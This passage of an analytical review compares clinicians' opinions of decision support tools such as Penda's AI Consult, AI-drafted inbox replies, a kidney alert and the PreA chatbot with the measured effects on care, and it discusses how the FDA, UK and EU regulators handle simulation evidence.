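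Obong'o and colleagues, in *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, followed the tool's use over eight months. Clinicians rated the advice in 31% of the cases where they used it, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But they used the tool in only 22% of visits (56,050 of 258,106). Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the period. The researchers partly blame overconfidence for the low use, since a clinician who feels sure of a diagnosis has little reason to click the button.

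A panel of physicians later examined 1,469 records from July to September of the same year. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The tool also helped. In 118 cases, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that was completely absent from the final version.

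The positive ratings gave almost no indication of the harmful advice. If clinicians rated 31% of the cases and 0.5% of those ratings were negative, they gave a negative rating in about one case in 650. The panel found harmful advice in about one in 13. Even if every negative rating had been for harmful advice, clinicians would have flagged only about 2% of it. Some may have spotted bad advice and ignored it without rating it, which would explain part of the gap, but more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the notes.

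Penda's own staff had missed the problem too. They audited 100 cases soon after the launch and found no unsafe advice, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the audit's standard, the probability of finding none in 100 cases would have been below one in a thousand, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Either the physicians on the panel judged the advice more strictly than the staff had, or the tool's advice got worse between the two reviews.

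### Fewer errors, mostly after encouragement

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

Penda randomly gave the new version to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran the same checks but hid the results. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the new version with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the new version.

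During the first month, clinicians with the tool had training, but nobody pressed them to act on its alerts. They left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, who could not see them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

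The table gives the reduction in errors relative to the comparison group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | After encouragement began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

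In absolute terms, the later reductions were from roughly 35% to 29% of visits for diagnostic errors and from 57% to 49% for treatment errors. Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the encouragement. That is plausible, but the increase in the effect on treatment errors could be due to chance (P is about 0.07, calculated from the published intervals). During the first month, Penda also fixed a technical fault that had made the alerts arrive too late to be useful, so encouragement was not the only change.

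All 36 clinicians who answered an anonymous survey said the tool had improved the quality of their care, and 75% of them called the improvement substantial. Another 21 clinicians who had the tool did not reply. Even if none of those 21 saw any benefit, 63% of the 57 clinicians with the tool still reported one.

The clinicians and the physician panel therefore agreed on the quality of care. But the panel could judge only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note from clinicians using it was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who examined a child's chest but didn't record it would have looked worse than one whom the software had reminded to record it. Better record-keeping probably accounts for part of the reduction in history-taking errors, but it is a less convincing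 explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions, which the panel also found.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, and several OpenAI employees were among the authors.

### The trial that measured patients' recovery

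A larger trial measuring patients' recovery began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics were randomly assigned to work with or without the automatic version of AI Consult. Researchers who did not know the group assignments telephoned patients after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

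Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. The researchers had planned for the tool to halve treatment failure, a much larger effect than the 13% reduction in treatment errors found in the earlier study. If failures also fell by 13%, from 2% of patients to about 1.7%, a trial would need around 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more after allowing for differences between clinicians. Some clinicians in the control group had probably also used AI Consult in the preceding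 months. They may have kept good habits from it, since Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts at the first check as the weeks went by.

The written records again improved. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and rated 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. They had less encouragement to use the tool than clinicians in the earlier study, because the trial offered no rewards for using it. No one could have predicted from the survey, in which everyone praised AI Consult, how often clinicians would disregard its advice.

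The clinicians' belief that AI Consult improves care is therefore reasonably well supported for what they decide and write down, but nobody has yet shown whether their patients recover more often. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda technical help and computing credits but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

### Relief without saved time

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. These tools are more useful for studying how well clinicians report their own time and effort than how well they judge clinical advice, because their main attraction is less typing and hospital computers log each step to the second. Drafts can still contain clinical advice. One suggested considering an X-ray for a sore elbow, and the physician removed the suggestion.

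Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 primary care physicians at the University of California San Diego. Fifty-two volunteers were randomly assigned to get AI-drafted replies either immediately or three weeks later, and 70 colleagues who had not volunteered did not get them. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), probably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. Their writing time did not clearly change, and their replies were 17.9% longer. On a typical message, that is about six more seconds of reading and perhaps four fewer of writing.

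The volunteers disagreed about whether they had saved time. One wrote that the tool "decreases time I spend on it", while another complained that it "ended up creating more work for me". Both may have been right about their own inboxes. But anyone relying on comments like the first would have expected the group to save time, and the logs do not show that it did.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the work of 162 Stanford clinicians in the five weeks before they got AI drafts with their work in five weeks of using them. The average time from opening a message to sending the reply rose by 12 seconds, which could be due to chance. Clinicians tended to agree before the pilot that the drafts would save time, and they agreed almost as strongly afterwards that the drafts had saved time (2.23 before and 2.29 after,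 where 1 is the strongest agreement).

The drafts could still have saved a little time without the logs showing it. Clinicians started from the draft in only about 20% of the replies for which they had one. If each draft they used had saved half a minute, the average over all replies would have dropped by about five seconds, too little for the study to detect. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study by Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring any saving because it separates the replies by how the physician wrote them. Physicians took a median of 153 seconds when they kept a good part of the draft and 157 when they started with a blank page. They wrote faster with the draft but took longer to begin. However, they chose when to use it, and may have kept drafts mainly for certain kinds of message.

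Garcia and colleagues also found a large drop in how demanding clinicians said their work was, from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and a smaller drop in exhaustion. A tool can make work less tiring without saving time. Editing a polite draft may be less tiring than writing one at the end of the day, for example, and only the clinician can report that. But 14 points is a surprisingly large drop for a tool that clinicians used in a minority of replies. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so a lighter summer workload or high hopes for the new tool may have contributed.

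Later work has found much the same pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. This gives a hospital some reason to buy such a tool to relieve its staff, but if it expects them to answer more messages per hour, it should check its logs first.

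### A kidney alert and an unexpected rise in deaths

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common in hospital patients and easy to overlook because the main early sign is a rise in one blood test, creatinine. Many hospitals therefore use computer alerts to warn clinicians when creatinine rises. These alerts follow a fixed rule and don't use AI. They seem unlikely to cause harm, since they only give clinicians accurate information about their patients.

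*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, with the alert randomly switched on or off for each patient. With the alert, 21.3% of patients had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% without it. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so a large benefit is unlikely.

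The two non-teaching hospitals had worse results. Physician's Weekly reports death rates there of 15.6% with the alert and 8.6% without it. These hospitals contributed only 765 patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap this wide would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, but examining several hospitals separately makes an extreme result more likely, so the finding is worrying but not conclusive. Wilson had no firm explanation, but wondered in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) whether clinicians had given too much fluid or been distracted.

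Hospital staff asked about similar alerts elsewhere judged their convenience rather than such risks. *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* reports that before another kidney alert system went live, 18 of 23 staff said they would like to use it and none was negative. Most of the 23 were nurses. *Computerized clinical decision support for the early recognition* describes interviews about a different system, in which clinicians universally disliked pop-ups because they interrupted work, and closed them as fast as they could. These opinions concerned alerts other than Yale's, so they cannot establish that opinion and effect diverged there, but neither set of answers could have revealed a risk of extra deaths.

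Earlier trials gave better warning. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial of such an alert, at the University of Pennsylvania, which compared 1,201 patients with the alert to 1,192 without it and found no difference in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* adds that surgical patients in that trial had more dialysis with the alert, and that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts had reported better outcomes for patients. The Pennsylvania trial was a good reason to doubt that the alert would help, and a weak hint that it might hurt some patients, though a hospital could easily have given more weight to the seven favourable studies.

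A simulation might have helped if the harm came from a specific reaction, such as giving fluid to everyone who triggered the alert. Researchers could have included a patient with heart failure, for whom extra fluid is dangerous, and watched what physicians ordered. But they would have had to suspect that reaction beforehand, and nobody had identified it even five years after the first trial. If distraction was the cause, a simulation with one patient at a time would not have shown it.

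The Yale result is also not enough reason to reject all such alerts. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, but kidney injury was less likely to get worse with an alert.

### A chatbot whose benefit physicians could see

Clinicians' opinions matched the measurements well in a trial of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before they see a specialist, suggests possible diagnoses and tests, and sends the specialist a report. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients of 111 specialists to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who went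 without, a reduction of 28.7%. The specialists' average rating of care coordination was 3.69 with the chatbot and 1.73 without.

The specialists were well placed to judge whether the reports shortened consultations. They saw patients with and without a report, perhaps often on the same day, and a difference of more than a minute is easy to notice when most consultations last four minutes. But they also knew which patients had a report, so enthusiasm for the project may have raised their ratings. A shorter consultation is only a benefit if the specialist still reaches the right diagnosis, which is much harder for specialists to judge during the consultation.

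### What clinicians are in a position to notice

People generally judge effort better than accuracy, but the message drafts suggest that they can judge a difference in effort only when it is fairly large. A physician who types less will probably remember that and forget the extra seconds spent reading. Accuracy is harder to judge because a convincing error looks just like good advice. This is also why prescribers in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues rated wrong recommendations almost as useful as correct ones. Clinicians can be surprised even by their own performance, as many of Penda's clinical officers were when they saw how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

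Most clinicians also rarely learn what happened to a patient after a visit, and what they do learn can mislead them. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of Penda's patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought further care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers looked for this pattern after the fact and could not reach many patients, but it would make sense if people go elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they wanted. A clinical officer who took the absence of complaints as a sign of good care would then have been more reassured about some inappropriate prescriptions than about appropriate ones.

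Striking successes are easy to remember. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home", she says. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The tool may well have made the difference for that child, but one such case would make any clinician think highly of a tool, whatever its effect on other patients. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and each clinical officer treated about 90. At that rate, a typical officer would have had about half a treatment failure fewer over the whole trial, which is too small a difference to notice.

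Harm can be just as hard to see. Suppose a physician at one of Yale's non-teaching hospitals treated 20 patients with kidney injury in a year. At the death rates in the trial, about three of them would die with the alert and about two without it. These patients are often very ill, so one more death would be unlikely to make the physician suspect the alert. The hospitals found the difference only because they switched the alert off for half of their patients and counted the deaths in both groups. Wilson told Medical Xpress that most institutions "wouldn't systematically test these things".

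## What regulators and reporting standards accept simulation for

Most hospitals have to trust that someone tested a tool properly before it went on sale. Regulators decide how thorough that testing must be, and some researchers want them to accept more evidence from simulations.

### The case for simulation as regulatory evidence

Software often changes faster than researchers can test it. Guo and colleagues write that a clinical study typically takes two to three years, so the company may have updated the product several times before the results appear. Submitting a proposal and getting ethical approval can take up to three years. Small companies have little money for such studies. Hospitals also want evidence before they use a product, but these companies need hospitals to use it to produce that evidence.

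Aifred's history partly supports this argument. The developers replaced the neural network between the simulation and the trial, and the trial's result will become less relevant if they replace it again. But the first replacement also made the 20 physicians' opinions out of date.

A simulation is at least cheaper to repeat. Guo and colleagues cite a cost of as little as $2,750, including set-up, staff and participants, from work on rapid usability testing published in 2006. That is plausible for finding faults in an interface, but a randomised comparison with hundreds of consultations would cost much more.

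In their Imperial College London overview, O'Driscoll and colleagues add that researchers can write cases about patients whom trials rarely recruit, and suggest using simulation to check updates after a product is on sale. For such updates, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes to an AI device and how it will assess them. Checking updates is one of the more convincing uses of simulation. If a trial had already shown that a tool helps patients, physicians could work through the same cases with the old and new versions, and researchers could check that the physicians' decisions had not got worse.

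Neither team wants simulation to replace trials. Guo and colleagues think simulation results alone are probably not enough for approval, particularly for higher-risk software. The Imperial overview recommends simulation mainly as one of several methods, for example to improve a product before an expensive trial.

### What experts want from a simulation study

In *Clinical Simulation in the Regulation of Software as a Medical Device*, O'Driscoll, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) asked experts how a regulator should judge a simulation study of medical software. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. Thirty-nine experts completed a preliminary questionnaire, and 33 of them completed both rounds of voting. This group consisted of 12 academics, 11 people from industry, seven regulators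 and three people from health policy. Seventeen of the 33 lived in the United Kingdom.

The team started with 19 possible criteria from the literature and had 55 after the experts commented. A criterion stayed in if at least 60% of the experts rated it important or very important and no more than 10% rated it unimportant. The Imperial overview misstates the second condition, implying that a criterion could qualify because more than 10% thought it unimportant. Under the second condition, four of the 35 experts in the first round could remove a criterion. That condition removed 11 criteria, including five that more than 60% had rated important. Another criterion fell short of 60%. The remaining 43 all passed the second round and became the SIROS framework, short for "simulation for regulation of software as a medical device".

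The table applies some of the criteria to the Aifred simulation.

| SIROS criterion | Experts who rated it important | Aifred simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss possible biases | 100% | The team acknowledged the lack of a control group and disclosed its links to the company |
| Use realistic clinical scenarios | 94% | Actors played patients in ten-minute consultations, one visit each |
| Describe later software updates | 94% | The trial used a newer network, which the developers described in a separate article |
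| Recruit clinicians who represent the intended users | 91% | Volunteers from both relevant specialties, 17 of 20 trained in Quebec |
| Discuss the limitations of the patient cases | 91% | The cases came from records in the network's training data |
| Describe the training | 88% | An opening talk and ten minutes of individual teaching |
| Assess usability | 79% | Observers took notes and physicians filled in questionnaires |
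| Declare funding and conflicts of interest | 67% | The team declared both |

The 67% score for funding and conflicts of interest is surprisingly low. The experts gave the same score to describing when the simulation took place, such as the time of day. The reviews by Garg's and Roshanov's teams found much better results when developers evaluated their own tools, so a regulator has good reason to ask who paid for an evaluation.

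Roche Diagnostics funded the framework and employed two of its authors, according to *Clinical Simulation in the Regulation of Software as a Medical Device*. A third author had co-founded a company that received Roche funding. Roche would benefit if regulators accepted simulations more readily, which is a reason to look at what the framework leaves out. The criteria can still be reasonable, and most of them would make a company's work harder.

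Researchers can meet most of the 43 criteria by describing, discussing or justifying something. For example, they should state how many clinicians took part, but there is no minimum number. No criterion requires a comparison group, a reference answer or cases in which the software's advice is wrong. A company could therefore meet every criterion with a study that only collected opinions. SIROS can help a regulator decide how far to trust a simulation's findings, but the regulator still has to judge whether those findings answer the right question.

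Regulators have few precedents to guide them. O'Driscoll and colleagues say that the FDA has authorised devices based partly or entirely on newer kinds of evidence, including simulations. However, the article they cite is about computer modelling, which is very different from watching physicians use a decision tool.

### Testing whether people can use a device safely

Regulators already rely on simulation for one purpose, checking that people can operate a medical device without dangerous mistakes. The American recommendations are in the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), a revision of 2016 guidance. A consultancy's summary, Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), describes the changes as mainly new definitions and terminology, with the core expectations unchanged.

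Human factors validation is the final test of a device's design. The FDA's 2016 guidance sets four conditions for it. Participants must represent the people who will use the device, they must perform every critical task, the design must be final, and the conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. A critical task is one in which a mistake could cause serious harm. For a prescribing tool, one such task might be checking that the record on the screen belongs to the patient being treated. Companies generally run these tests in simulated conditions, and the FDA asks for testing in actual use only when simulation is inadequate.

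The FDA expects companies to judge success at critical tasks by observing participants, and not to rely solely on what participants think. It also wants observers to record "close calls", in which a user makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time. Interviews come afterwards and cannot replace observation, because a user may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. The FDA still values interviews because, it says, users more often avoid serious errors but point out something confusing that could have caused one.

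Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023) says that the main goal of testing a medical device is to make sure it is safe and effective, although it acknowledges that developers also want to know what users like and dislike. It describes IEC 62366-1, an international standard, as a general plan for such testing that regulators outside the United States widely accept.

The FDA asks companies to find the cause of every serious error in these tests, not to estimate how often it happens, so its usual minimum of 15 participants per user group can be smaller than the sample needed to measure rare errors. Researchers can also stage a rare but dangerous situation so that all 15 participants face it, though the test still cannot show whether one user in 100 would get it wrong.

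The Aifred simulation would have fallen short as a validation test, and not only because it had few participants from each specialty. The FDA normally expects participants to live in the United States. It also expects a gap between training and testing, because people forget what they have learned, and the physicians at McGill started their consultations soon after the training. But the sessions were an early test of a product still in development. The FDA calls this formative evaluation, and its rules for it are much looser, allowing even the company's own employees to take part.

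The difference also affects how a company can respond to problems found in testing. When physicians had difficulties with Aifred, its developers planned longer training, which was reasonable at that stage. After a validation test, the FDA would not accept a promise of more training or clearer instructions without new data showing that these changes reduced the risk.

Some mistakes are failures of understanding, which an observer cannot see. The FDA suggests testing understanding with open, neutrally worded questions. For Aifred, testers might ask physicians what a 42% chance of remission means and whether it is a reason to prescribe an antidepressant at all. One physician in the simulation seems to have misread a high percentage in this way, and asking how useful the percentages were would not have revealed the mistake.

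FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) describes three categories of application, and only the third requires a validation test. A company whose new device has no critical tasks can explain why it has none instead of running the test. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that a company may also avoid a new test for a modified device, even if the change affects a critical task, by giving objective evidence that the device's existing safeguards still work.

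A perfect validation result would not show whether the software's advice is good. A physician who correctly reads "42%" has used the software without error, even if the true chance is 20%.

### Reporting standards for simulations, clinic studies and trials

Researchers have separate checklists for reporting each stage of testing. Each checklist covers the facts readers need at that stage, including some that opinion surveys leave out. The checklists don't set a pass mark, and a weak study can meet every item.

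The main checklist for simulations is a 2016 set of additions to two general standards, CONSORT for randomised trials and STROBE for observational studies. Researchers who follow it describe the simulator or actors, the surroundings, the scenario, any feedback or debriefing, and how they introduced participants to the simulation, so that another team could repeat the study or judge how much its setting influenced the results. The two papers on the Aifred sessions give most of this information, including the angle of the laptop.

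In DECIDE-AI, their guideline for early clinic studies, Vasey and colleagues ask researchers to report usability, how closely clinicians followed the tool's advice, why they departed from it, what errors occurred and how use changed with practice. Aifred's 2020 clinic study in Quebec predates the guideline. Its researchers reported physicians' reasons for trusting the tool but could not show how much the tool's predictions changed prescriptions.

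CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items about AI to the checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how they handled poor or missing input data, and how its output contributed to clinicians' decisions. They should also analyse the software's errors or explain why they did not. The item on decisions is particularly relevant to Aifred because the trial article does not compare the drugs the two groups prescribed.

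### Decision tools that escape device regulation in the United States

A developer needs no FDA approval if its software does not legally count as a medical device. In December 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out four conditions that such software must meet:

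1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It provides enough information about the basis for a recommendation that the professional does not have to rely primarily on it.

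The FDA interpreted these conditions more generously in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, or a patient's risk of a particular disease, as a device. Under the new guidance, the FDA will not enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. It takes the same approach to some risk scores, such as software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it would need FDA review.

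Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* calls the FDA's recent activity a significant shift, and notes that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome parts of the change but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients. They were writing about the 6 January version, which the FDA replaced on 29 January.

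Whether a tool like Aifred would now be exempt is unclear. In favour of exemption, it gives a professional several options and works from questionnaire answers instead of scans or continuous measurements. The fourth condition is the most doubtful. Aifred lists up to five facts that influenced each percentage, but a physician cannot work out from them whether 42%, for example, is a sound estimate. The company was preparing a US application in 2024, so it evidently expected to need approval.

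The fourth condition assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently. The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because showing prescribers facts about the patient did not protect them from wrong advice. A developer could test the assumption in a simulation by including some wrong recommendations with the usual explanations. This would be a better use of 20 physicians' time than asking whether they found the explanations helpful.

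A hospital assessing an exempt tool may have only the evidence the developer chose to collect, which could be a survey of satisfied users. The rules for newer kinds of AI are also unsettled. Medmarc (2026) reports that in August the FDA asked for comments on how to oversee generative AI, which includes the language models behind tools such as AI Consult.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened the AI Airlock programme in 2024. A small number of companies work with the regulator to test AI medical devices under supervision and try to establish what evidence such products need. Simulated settings are useful for this because a company can try out a safeguard before any patient depends on it. But taking part in the programme does not amount to approval.

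In the European Union, AI software that counts as a medical device must pass a conformity assessment before general use in clinics. The manufacturer has to justify its clinical evidence, but official guidance does not specify in detail what evidence medical AI needs. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to help decide this. The EU funded the CORE-MD project to advise on high-risk devices, but the score has no official status and does not cover large language models.

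The score adds up four ratings from 1 to 3, where higher numbers mean more risk:

- how serious the patient's condition is (non-serious, serious or critical)
- what the software does (informs a decision, drives it, or diagnoses or treats)
- how widely developers have tested it on data unlike its training data
- how transparent it is and how easily a person can check its output

Rademakers and colleagues recommend extensive clinical evaluation before approval if the first two ratings add up to at least 5, or the first three to at least 6. At the maximum total of 12, the evaluation would probably include a randomised trial. Software with low scores could go on sale with less evidence if the manufacturer collects more afterwards. Some low-risk tools, and new versions with changes such as better usability, might need no further studies in patients. Simulation could be enough for such an update.

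Aifred would need extensive evaluation under this system. Moderate to severe depression is at least a serious condition (2), and suggesting treatments scores 3, which already reaches the first threshold. A more lenient assessor might say the software only drives the decision (2). But Aifred's developers tested the newer network on patients from the same studies that supplied the training data, which probably scores 3 and at best 2. The first three ratings would then total 6 or 7, enough to reach the second threshold. Favourable opinions from a simulation centre would not change any of these ratings.

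Human supervision also counts for less under CORE-MD than under American law. Rademakers and colleagues do not treat software as low-risk just because a clinician is supposed to check its output. They argue that nobody yet has a rigorous way to ensure that explanations help users recognise bad advice. The experiments with wrong recommendations support their caution.
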